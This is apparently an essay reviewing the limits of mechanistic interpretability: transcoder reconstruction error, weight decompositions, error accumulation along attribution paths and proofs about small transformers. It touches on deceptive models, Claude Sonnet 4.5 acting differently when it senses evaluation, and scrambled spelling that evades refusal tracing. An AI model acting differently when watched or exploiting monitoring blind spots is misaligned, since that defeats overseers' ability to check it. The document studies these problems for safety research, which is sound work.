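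Another commenter agreed in principle but objected that no such explanation exists. As far as the commenter knew, researchers had never accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they had tried to explain. The commenter cited results from causal scrubbing, a test in which researchers replace activations with values from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

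The opening statement of the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* similarly argues that current work fails to explain much of models' performance, and that this is a sign the field is far from ambitious success and probably also from being useful. The inference about usefulness is the weaker one, since the Texas experiment shows that a partial explanation can support a specific claim. For now, though, poor coverage is a decisive objection to running only the understood part of a model.

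Nanda objected to how researchers currently use the word "understand". He thinks the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders can contain a lot that researchers haven't examined, for example in the exact values of the activations or in features whose labels don't quite match their meaning.

The exact activation values of features could carry a lot of information. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token. If later layers could distinguish 16 levels of activation for each one, the levels would carry 4 bits per feature, or about 940 bits per token. A label such as "Texas" explains why a feature is active, but not why its value is 10.3 rather than 10.7.

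Researchers could respond by rounding every activation to the few levels that their explanation accounts for. Any information lost in rounding would then count as reconstruction error, and a drop in performance would show how much the model had relied on it. This would make the proposal safer, but it would also lower the share of the model that counts as understood.

Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. He expects that understanding 99.9 percent of a model would involve a very long tail of heuristics, and he doesn't know what might emerge from combining many things that make sense individually. Leaving out the unexplained part doesn't address this objection, because the dangerous combination would consist entirely of explained parts. The explanation would include the ordinary abilities that deception draws on, such as predicting how someone will react.

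He also thought there was more than a 0.1 percent chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something harmful into a system that people think they understand. But he called all of this pedantry compared with his actual concern, tractability, and conceded that a stricter definition of understanding might change his mind. So the disagreement was mostly about whether anyone could reach 99.9 percent and what that figure would measure.

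### Decomposing the weights

The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closer to a complete account than a transcoder does, at least in its aims. It covers the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Each subcomponent is a matrix of rank one, which means that it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. For a weight matrix W,

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, U_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. A second network estimates an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. If g_c is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent there, fully or partly, without changing the model's output.

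To enforce this, training repeatedly replaces W with a weakened version,

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

where each m_c lies anywhere between g_c and 1, and m_Δ lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The predictions with W′ should match the original's. Some of the multipliers are random, while an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep Δ small, keep the number of important subcomponents low, and discourage subcomponents that are important too often.

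Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents are used, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. How well they reproduce the original model depends on which of them are running. All the figures below leave out Δ, and the last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the reconstruction's.

| Parts running | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
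|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The row with a loss of 2.94 is a small-scale version of the proposal to run only what is understood. It also shows how ambiguous "99.9 percent of a model" is. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.83. On a scale from that to the original's 2.71, the reduced model achieves

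(10.83 − 2.94) / (10.83 − 2.71) ≈ 0.97

or 97 percent of the improvement. Measured by training compute, it achieves only 12 percent. The first figure flatters the decomposition, because much of the improvement over uniform guessing comes from easy facts such as which words are common. For someone who wants an overseer with the original's abilities, the second figure is more informative, though still only a rough guide.

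The reduced model also can't run on its own. The network that estimates importance takes the original model's activations as input, so the original has to run first to determine which subcomponents to keep. An unexplained mechanism could therefore still affect the output by influencing which subcomponents are kept.

### How much robustness an explanation needs

Bushnaq and colleagues use an absurd decomposition to show why it isn't enough to remove all the unimportant parts at once. It has one component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is called important only there. A final component makes all the components sum to the original weights. The parts account for all the weights and reproduce every training output, but they are just a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the original model.

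Under the stricter test, researchers should be able to leave the second input's component, or any other combination of unimportant components, running on the first input without changing the output. Components that each produce a whole answer on their own would fail this test because they would interfere with one another. Passing it would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model on one input and another set explains it on a second, running both sets together should still give the right output on both.

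The actual decomposition passes only a mild version of the test. An optimiser searched for the most damaging combination of removals, but could remove only parts that are supposed to be unimportant on the given input. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps, 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. At 40.2, the weakened model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

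Complete robustness isn't the right goal either, because an optimiser can add up effects that would normally cancel. Imagine 10,000 idle components, each of which shifts some output by 0.01 in a random direction. When all of them run, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 1. An optimiser that keeps only the roughly 5,000 positive ones gets a total of 50. To survive this, a decomposition would have to count thousands of nearly irrelevant components as important on every input, and the explanation would no longer be short.

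Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone might realistically perform to understand or edit the model, and on which inputs. If the decomposition is unlikely to fail in any of those cases, its failures elsewhere may not matter. They accept that a description that omits the idle circuits is only mostly faithful, but think this is usually worth it for a shorter description.

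That is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it is less suitable for a safety claim, where the cases that matter are not the ones researchers would have chosen. The 320-step result, though, is less alarming than it looks, because the optimiser searches over ways to damage the network's internals, and the original network never runs with those parts missing. The result therefore doesn't reveal a hidden mechanism, but it does undermine the inference that whatever the explanation left out makes no difference, because parts that are unimportant individually can matter together.

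### What the parts leave unexplained

If Δ is included, the parts add up to the original weights exactly, because Δ is defined as whatever the other parts leave out, like the error nodes in an attribution graph. Even if Δ were zero, listing all the parts would not fully explain the model.

Knowing what each part does alone is not enough to know what the parts do together. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If one subcomponent supplies an input of 3 and another supplies −2, the neuron outputs 3 with the first alone, 0 with the second alone and 1 with both. The separate effects add up to 3, so studying each subcomponent alone would miss that the second one reduces the output. With 205 subcomponents in use at a token position, there are 20,910 pairs. Most of them probably don't interact. Early results from Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that interactions may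 be simpler than in the worst case, but they describe this evidence as far from definitive.

Their attribution graphs don't fill this gap. A graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. A full explanation would be an algorithm that someone could run in the model's place.

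A list of subcomponents is also not a list of mechanisms. One mechanism may use subcomponents from several weight matrices, but the grouping method only combines subcomponents that are important at the same token position. Some attention circuits copy text by matching the current token against an earlier one, so the subcomponents that do the matching may never be important at the same position and would not be grouped. In other cases, a single subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Someone who found one job could consider the subcomponent explained and miss the other. The penalty on frequent importance is meant to split such subcomponents, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

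Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on which matrix it belongs to, so the 10,000 in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The matrices they decompose contain about 28 million. The decomposition therefore doesn't make the description of the whole model much shorter, if at all. It does make the description of how the model processes any single token much shorter, because only 2 percent of the subcomponents matter for that token.

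### Whether completeness is worth pursuing

If the number of parts grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion parameters would have around 350 million of them. Other models would have to do most of the labelling. Barez and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of automatic explanations, and give 5 percent as an example. This works well for estimating an error rate, but poorly for a completeness claim. If 58 labels were wrong, the chance that the sample would contain none of them is

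0.95^58 ≈ 0.05

and this holds whether the list has ten thousand entries or 350 million. Fifty-eight parts could be plenty for a dangerous mechanism, given that the pruned graph for closing a bracket has 14.

Costs like these are one reason for the pragmatic programme set out by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, researchers can make models safer without fully understanding them. They should choose tasks that are measurable on today's models and serve as proxies for problems in future ones, then use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

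Another example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being evaluated. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, and examined how the model then behaved. They did this without explaining how the model recognises a test.

The result is useful, but it supports some claims better than others. A very incomplete explanation is enough to support the claim that suppressing the direction changes the model's behaviour, because this is a presence claim. It is a much stronger claim that the model now behaves as it would with real users, because this assumes the model has no other way left to recognise the test. A pragmatic method can work without a complete explanation, but the conclusions people draw from it may still depend on one.

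The ambitious programme aims to reverse-engineer models fully. Barez and colleagues base their account on a 2025 essay by Leo Gao. The programme's supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in future systems. They accept that current methods do badly on strict measures, so they propose starting with looser ones and tightening them as methods improve. One measure is whether people can use a feature's description to predict when the feature will be active. Another is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

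Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious programme high on robustness to deception and low on scalability, and the pragmatic programme medium on robustness and high on scalability. They recommend the ambitious programme to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. It seems the right programme for that goal, but the high robustness rating applies to a finished explanation. An unfinished one can miss harmful behaviour, as any other search can, and the most thorough attempt described here covers a model with four layers.

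Nanda used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide them for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He also considers it inconsistent to criticise behavioural tests for their flaws while overlooking equally deep flaws in interpretability. He still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one layer of defence among several. Incomplete layers can still help when combined. For example, if behavioural tests miss 30 percent of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 40 percent, together they miss 12 percent, provided that their failures are independent.

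He makes an exception for research done by AI systems. Large numbers of automated researchers could, for example, inspect every feature of an autoencoder in detail, and he doesn't feel able to predict what they would achieve. This would help with the amount of work a complete explanation takes more than with its other problems, since people would have to trust the automated researchers.

The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the pragmatic programme from the other side. Studying model internals takes extra effort, and the post argues that if researchers judge this work only against easier methods that ignore the internals, the work that survives will be whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. The decomposition of the small model shows how this could happen. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single subcomponent by hand to make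 the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. By the pragmatic standard, fine-tuning was the better method, even though the task was chosen to suit the decomposition. But fine-tuning did not explain how the model predicts emoticons, and only explanations of that kind could add up to a complete one.

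A third approach is to build models that are easier to explain. In a model with sparse weights, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. A neuron in the small model's MLPs normally takes input from all 768 values in the residual stream. If only one weight in a hundred were nonzero, it would take input from about eight, and a person could trace its connections by hand. Researchers can study such a model directly, without a replacement model, so there is no reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues describe this work as a practical change in pursuit of the ambitious goal, and say it is unclear whether it can lead to complete understanding.

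Sparse weights would remove only one source of doubt. People could still mislabel a neuron or overlook an interaction, and if they explained a behaviour with a small circuit, they would still have to show that the rest of the network did not contribute. A larger problem is that the developer may not deploy the sparse model. A network with most of its weights fixed at zero will usually predict less well than a dense one of the same dimensions, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to deploy the dense one. If the developer then cites the sparse model as evidence about the dense one, the sparse model has become a replacement model, and the differences between the two count as error again.

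## How errors accumulate along attribution paths

An explanation of how a model reached an answer usually has several steps, and the replacement model can be wrong at each one. How these errors accumulate depends on how researchers use the replacement model. When they run it by itself, each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. When they trace an answer back to its causes, they lose part of the explanation at every step. When they predict the effect of an intervention, the prediction can fail even on a prompt where the replacement and the original model agree exactly.

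### Running the replacement model by itself

Let δ(ℓ) be the length of the difference between the two models' residual streams after layer ℓ. The replacement's next layer would make some error even if it received the original's activations. Call the largest such error d. The layer also receives activations that already differ from the original's, and it multiplies that difference by at most some factor L. So

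δ(ℓ+1) ≤ L δ(ℓ) + d

Both models start from the same tokens, so δ(0) = 0. Applying the inequality n times gives

δ(n) ≤ d (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = d (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

For L = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the sum is simply nd.

The bound is reached only if each layer's new error points the same way as the errors that have already built up. If the directions are unrelated, the squared lengths add instead, and the typical total is d √(1 + L² + … + L²ⁿ⁻²). For 18 layers and d = 1, the results are:

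| Amplification L | Worst case | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 128 | 40 |

Halving d halves every figure in the table, while lowering L from 1.2 to 1 divides the worst case by seven. The unexplained share reflects d only on average and does not measure L.

The inequality needs another term for a cross-layer transcoder, because its features write directly to many later layers. An error in a layer 3 feature damages the reconstruction at every later layer, as well as the input to layer 4.

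Later layers respond to the size of an error relative to the residual stream, because they normalize the stream before they read it. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models, including their 18-layer one, the length of the stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. If it grew by 5 percent per layer, it would be 2.4 times as long after 18 layers, and the relative size of an error of constant length would fall to about 42 percent of its original value. But the same growth would also shrink the relative size of information that later layers use, so the model has to keep amplifying it. An error in an amplified direction grows too.

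Measured accumulation is often far below the worst case. The image generator in *DifFRACT* has 16 layers and runs four times per picture, each time starting from its previous output, so an early error passes through 64 layers. With L = 1.2, the bound would allow a final error more than 580,000 times as large as d. Yet the pictures kept their composition when all 32 MLPs were replaced and no errors were added back. The 98.7 percent agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* also suggests that accumulation can be mild, though it was measured on a narrow set of prompts. The two models with sparser transcoders in that paper did at least as well as the two with standard ones, but the models also differed in size.

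Anthropic's 18-layer replacement is less encouraging, since it agreed with the original model on only half of a harder set of prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of transcoders with neuron-based replacements also shows that similar errors per layer can lead to very different final outputs. One likely reason is that they trained the corrections for all layers of the neuron-based replacements together, partly on the final output, which rewards corrections that keep errors from building up.

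### Tracing an answer back

Researchers avoid this forward accumulation on a single prompt by adding the recorded errors back in, which gives the local replacement model. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards from the answer stops when it reaches one.

Suppose a share q of every node's input comes from features or input tokens, and the rest from error nodes. After n steps back, researchers can trace a share qⁿ of the influence. If q is 90 percent, they can trace 59 percent after five steps and 35 percent after ten. Tracing 99 percent over ten steps would require a q of 99.9 percent.

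Real graphs branch, so Ameisen and colleagues use a matrix to add up the paths. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide the incoming edges of each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix A has a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² give the influence along paths with two edges, those of A³ along paths with three, and so on. The total influence is

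B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

For example, suppose an output receives 6 units from feature a, −2 from feature b and 2 from an error node. After normalization, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Feature a gets 90 percent of its own input from tokens and 10 percent from errors, while feature b gets half from each. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches back to the tokens without meeting an error node:

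0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64

The completeness score is the average non-error share of the three nodes' inputs, weighted by their influence on the output (1 for the output itself, 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b):

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.80

Completeness therefore measures how well the graph explains a typical step, while replacement measures how well it explains whole paths. The gap between the two scores tends to grow as paths get longer.

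This accounts for the large gap between the replacement scores of Anthropic's cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, 0.61 and 0.37, despite their similar completeness scores. The average path from input to output had 2.3 edges in a cross-layer graph and 3.7 in a per-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives

0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

which is very close to the reported replacement scores. The closeness is partly luck, because the figures come from two different prompts. The scores belong to graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", and the path lengths to graphs for an analogy about capital cities. None of these figures is an average over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also computed average scores over 260 short passages, and there too the biggest improvement came from switching to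 cross-layer transcoders. Adding features helped a good deal as well, with diminishing returns.

People rarely read the full graph, and completeness falls further if pruned nodes count as errors. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting kept 55 nodes, which gave a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. If each step keeps 0.70 of the influence, about a third remains after three steps. The simplified diagrams used to present findings contain even less of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams, because they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as arithmetic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar gap in earlier work with sparse autoencoders, where the circuits that researchers interpreted had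 a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

Newer graphs can score much better without a smaller reconstruction error. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Its transcoders leave 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained, about twice as much as Anthropic's did on its 18-layer model. The scores fit the product rule, since 0.95 multiplied over four steps gives 0.81. But the two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison does not show that the newer transcoders are better.

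### Where the trace breaks

A graph can have a high average score and still fail completely at the step that matters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested this by changing a single fact in a model's weights with the editing method MEMIT, then building graphs for the edited model with a transcoder trained on the unedited one. Across 20 such edits, the replacement score on prompts about the changed fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about related but unchanged facts, neither score changed much.

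The product rule explains part of the difference. If completeness fell from 0.95 to 0.89 at each of four steps, the share of influence that survives the whole path would fall from 0.81 to 0.63, a drop of 0.18. A drop of 0.3 is larger, which suggests the new errors were on nodes that much of the influence passes through.

The experimenters also trained the transcoder further on the edited model's activations on general Wikipedia text, but this did not restore the replacement score. General text presumably mentions any one edited fact very rarely, so the transcoder had few relevant examples to learn from. The same would apply to a mechanism that a model acquired during later training and uses only on unusual prompts. Average fidelity would hardly change, but researchers could no longer trace the paths through the new mechanism.

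Unusual prompts can cause large reconstruction errors even when the model hasn't changed. Ameisen and colleagues examined a request for an Office macro that would find and steal passwords, written with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Under the product rule, q was close to zero at one step, so the explained share of the whole path was also close to zero, however well the transcoder reconstructed the other steps.

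Researchers can still say that features related to refusal were active, and they could test whether these features affect the answer. But they can't use this graph to claim that the model refused because it recognised an attempt to steal passwords, since it might have responded to the odd spelling instead. This failure matters for safety because people who want to get past a model's safeguards have a reason to write in ways that are rare in training data.

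### Shorter paths can hide real steps

Shorter attribution paths accumulate less error. If each step explains 90 percent, a seven-step path explains only 48 percent. Per-layer transcoders are also vulnerable to what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If one layer's transcoder misses a concept that the model amplifies over many layers, the trace ends at that layer, even if every other layer has a feature for the concept.

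On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder removed this risk by replacing the long chain of Copenhagen features with features at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other over several layers. None of this appears in the cross-layer graph. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph omits real steps, and the resulting shorter paths may have raised its replacement score.

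Neither graph shows which account is right, but an intervention in the original model could help. If Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other, suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer should weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers. If the concept of Copenhagen simply persists from layer 1, suppressing the Denmark features should have little effect on the later Copenhagen features.

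Comparisons of replacement scores are fairest between replacement models of the same design. Across designs, a higher score can mean that a replacement reproduces more of the original model's activity, or that it takes fewer steps than the original.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of how language models plan ahead, points out that the local replacement model matches the original only on the given input, because its error terms are specific to that input.

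To see what happens under an intervention, write the original MLP's output as y(x) = ŷ(x) + e(x), where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. On the studied prompt the input is x₀, and the local replacement model keeps the error e(x₀) as a constant. If an intervention changes the input to x₀ + δ, the original outputs ŷ(x₀ + δ) + e(x₀ + δ), while the local replacement outputs ŷ(x₀ + δ) + e(x₀). The difference between them is

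e(x₀ + δ) − e(x₀) ≈ (J_original − J_transcoder) δ

where the two Jacobians are the tables of derivatives that Olah's extra penalty compares. So the new error does not depend on how large e was on the prompt. It depends on how differently the two networks respond to a change, and it then passes from layer to layer as in the accumulation bound.

Suppose the original passes on a change in full at every step of a chain, while the replacement passes on 80 percent of it. After one step, the predicted effect is 20 percent too small. After five steps, it is about a third of the real effect, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If the replacement instead passed on 120 percent, the prediction after five steps would be about 2.5 times the real effect. Both replacements could have zero reconstruction error on the prompt itself.

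Ameisen and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in the 18-layer model. They made the same change at a single token position in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. Some changes added a random direction, some added the direction a feature responds to, and others altered a feature in an earlier layer. At each later layer, they calculated the difference between each model's activations with and without the change, then compared these differences between the two models.

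One layer after the intervention, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For other starting layers and kinds of intervention, the similarity after one layer was around 0.6 to 0.8. Both measures got worse with distance, so predictions were reasonably good over a few layers but much worse over many.

The two figures fit together. If the predicted effect is s times as long as the real one and has a cosine similarity of c with it, the squared error, as a share of the squared length of the real effect, is

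1 + s² − 2sc

With c = 0.8 and the right length (s = 1), the error is 0.4. If the predicted effect has the same direction but is three times the right length, the error is 5.2. Predicting no effect would give an error of 1.

Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions of an effect's direction got worse gradually, while errors in its predicted size could become catastrophic. They suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. In the original model, a large disturbance also increases the factor by which the next layer divides its input, which limits the damage. The local replacement model keeps that factor fixed.

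Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors, but their predicted directions were slightly worse and their errors in predicted size grew faster. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders predicted broadly similar directions. The per-layer transcoders' squared error was lower one layer after the intervention but then accumulated slightly faster, possibly because their paths are longer. A developer therefore could not show that an attribution graph had become more reliable by citing a fall in its unexplained share.

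These results can be consistent with the rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' influence scores and the measured effects of removing features, because a rank correlation only compares the order of the effects. The correlation would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large. The removals also covered just three layers at a time, starting with the feature's own.

Similarly, the case studies are compatible with the decay because most of them test rough predictions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final digit of either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact, as the graph implied. The exact answers did not follow a consistent pattern. With the features for 6 suppressed, the model answered 98,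 as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

Researchers also have to choose how to let an intervention spread. Ameisen and colleagues use the term iterative patching for recomputing the features in each layer as a change moves through the network. This captures knock-on effects, but each round of recomputing adds error. They therefore mostly used constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs in a range of layers and lets the network respond only after that range. Constrained patching is more precise, but it overwrites any knock-on effects within the range. A researcher therefore can't use one intervention on layers 1 to 5 to confirm a chain that starts at layer 1 and acts through layers 3 and 5. She has to test the links separately or use a shorter range.

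### What a guarantee costs

Under the strict standard, a safety claim should hold for every original compatible with the evidence. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this kind of standard to models so simple that the true answer is known. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

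Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across the models Gross and colleagues studied. They wanted to prove a lower limit on accuracy with far less computation by using their explanation of how the models work. Where the explanation leaves a value unspecified, the proof has to assume the most harmful one. A proof that used a little of the explanation guaranteed 95.3 percent accuracy and needed about four million times less computation than running every input. Shorter proofs that relied on more of the explanation guaranteed about 70 percent at best.

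The loss came partly from small errors that compound. The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated the simple, dominant structure of each matrix from a remainder that looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. To avoid the cost of multiplying the matrices out, they tried to limit this effect from measures of the matrices' size:

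| Method | Limit on the effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply | 43 |
| Find the root of each matrix's summed squared entries, then multiply | 2,732 |

In the same units, the attention score rises by about 7 when a number increases by 1, so an error of 1.85 could not make the head prefer 40 to 41. An error of 10.7 could, and an error of 43 could make it prefer 35 to 41. The limit of 2,732 is about six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63, so with that limit the explanation can't be used to guarantee which number gets more attention. All the rows describe the same model and differ only in what is known about how its errors combine.

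Gross and colleagues recovered much of the loss by bounding the differences within each row of a matrix instead of the matrix's overall size. For one family of proofs, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 28.4 to 67.5 percent. The guarantees were also better for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. Knowing more about a model's structure can therefore replace some of the computation in a proof.

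This example has only four matrices in one layer. A large model has many more, along with MLPs, which the models in this example lack. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why errors fail to compound. Someone might then have a correct explanation of every part of a model and still be unable to show, without a huge computation, that the leftover errors stay small when combined. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases. These would take less computation, but would support a weaker claim than a proof that something never happens.

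### Cancellation and damping

One could argue that worst-case bounds are a poor guide because networks tolerate errors well in practice. The remainders in the small transformer largely cancelled. Gross and colleagues mention work by Hänni and colleagues in which even randomly initialised networks corrected errors. Ameisen and colleagues note that parts of a model that were inactive before an intervention may become active and dampen its effect.

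This is a good reason to expect moderate errors in the replacement's ordinary output, but a weaker reason to trust the explanation. If the original dampens a disturbance through parts that the replacement lacks, the replacement will overestimate the disturbance's effect. A complete explanation would have to include the damping, since it is itself a mechanism.

Damping also depends on direction. Suppose an early error has a length of 10 units, with a component of 1 unit (1 percent of the squared error) along a direction that the model amplifies by a factor of 1.2 per layer. The remaining component, about 9.95 units long, lies in directions that shrink by a factor of 0.8 per layer. After 18 layers, the amplified component has grown to about 27 units and the other has shrunk to 0.18. A missed mechanism is more likely than random noise to lie in a direction that later layers amplify, because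 the model uses that mechanism.

Cancellation can also make the graph scores misleading. The scores use absolute values, so two error nodes that contribute +5 and −5 to a feature count as 10 units of unexplained influence, even though their net contribution is zero. A low replacement score can therefore exaggerate how much of the answer is unexplained on a given prompt. But on another prompt, only one of the two errors might be present, and its 5 units would not be cancelled.

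### Links, origins and absent paths

A claim about a short link, such as "the Texas features help to activate the features for Austin", involves only one step at which error can accumulate. Predictions one layer ahead are roughly right in direction, and researchers can check the link in the original model.

Claims about where an answer came from can also hold despite reconstruction error, even when the path is long. To show that "Dallas" contributed to "Austin", researchers can change the start of the path in the original model and see whether the end changes. The original model performs all the steps in between, including those the transcoder failed to reproduce, so errors in the graph do not accumulate in the result. For the scrambled request, researchers could rewrite one phrase at a time and see when the model stops refusing. This would show which words caused the refusal, but not how.

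The route between the two ends is harder to establish. Each intermediate step needs its own test, and passing these tests shows only that the steps contribute. A claim that most of the influence took this route still depends on how much influence can be traced back to the input without passing through an error node.

Accumulated error most weakens claims that no path of some kind exists. With 100 features active in each of five layers, there can be 100⁵, or 10 billion, paths through the graph. The influence matrix B sums over all of them, but a zero entry doesn't rule out a path between two nodes on the graph's prompt, because an error node may carry influence from the source and has no incoming edge to show it. A zero would rule out a path if the graph had no error nodes and included every kind of influence.

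A path can also run through the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions later showed that three "correct answer" features were crucial. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, introduced a way to break down attention computations too, which should make some of these paths visible.

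Researchers can often test an absence claim about a specific source without a graph. To check whether a user's stated nationality affects a refusal, they can change the nationality in the prompt and run the original model. This tests every path at once, including those through attention and the unexplained activity. If the answer and its probability stay the same, nationality had no net effect on the answer to that prompt, though two paths with effects of +3 and −3 could still cancel. Researchers can't test a claim that no path anywhere leads to deception this way, because there is no specific source to change, and such a path could run through any error node in the graph.

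## Attempts to set a numerical threshold

A threshold such as "a replacement model may leave at most 5 percent of the variance unexplained" would also need to specify the inputs on which to measure the error and the claim the replacement has to support. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7 percent unexplained on average, but on the scrambled words of one harmful request, almost all the nodes in the attribution graph were error nodes. The tolerable error also depends on the claim. Researchers could show that the model uses "Texas" to get to "Austin" despite the 21.7 percent error, but a replacement with an error of only 0.25 percent can omit a mechanism that writes 5 units on every token.

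A usable threshold has to specify the safety claim it supports, the error measure, the value that measure must stay below, and the inputs on which it must do so. Most existing proposals specify the measure but leave the claim or the value open.

### Average error and average loss

Researchers have not agreed on a maximum for the unexplained share. They mostly use the share to compare replacement models. They assume that if two models use the same number of active features, the one with the lower error is better, but this is not always true.

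Suppose an activation can contain two orthogonal features, a and b, each with a strength of 1. Both are active on 60 percent of inputs, and each is active alone on 20 percent. An autoencoder has two units but can use only one per input. If its units are exactly a and b, it misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.6. If its units are a and the mixture (a + b)/√2, it makes an error only when b is active alone. The squared error is then 0.5, so the average over all inputs is 0.1. Any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.6 would reject the autoencoder with the correct features and accept the one with a false feature.

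Training an autoencoder to reduce error can also lead it to learn the wrong features. In a toy model with 50 known features, about 11 of which were active on a typical input, an autoencoder that could use only one unit at a time learned units with almost no relation to the true features. It still had a lower error than an autoencoder that was given the true features under the same restriction. When it could use 11 units at a time, it learned all 50 features correctly. A maximum error is therefore more meaningful if the number of active units is right, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

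A threshold on prediction loss is closer to behaviour, and the most demanding threshold of this kind uses pretraining compute recovered. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues would fail a 90 percent cut-off, since it recovered only 82 percent even with every subcomponent running. They note that papers rarely report this measure and that comparing it across models assumes the developers trained them about equally efficiently. The main earlier figure they cite is the 10 percent that Gao and colleagues recovered in 2024 when they replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features.

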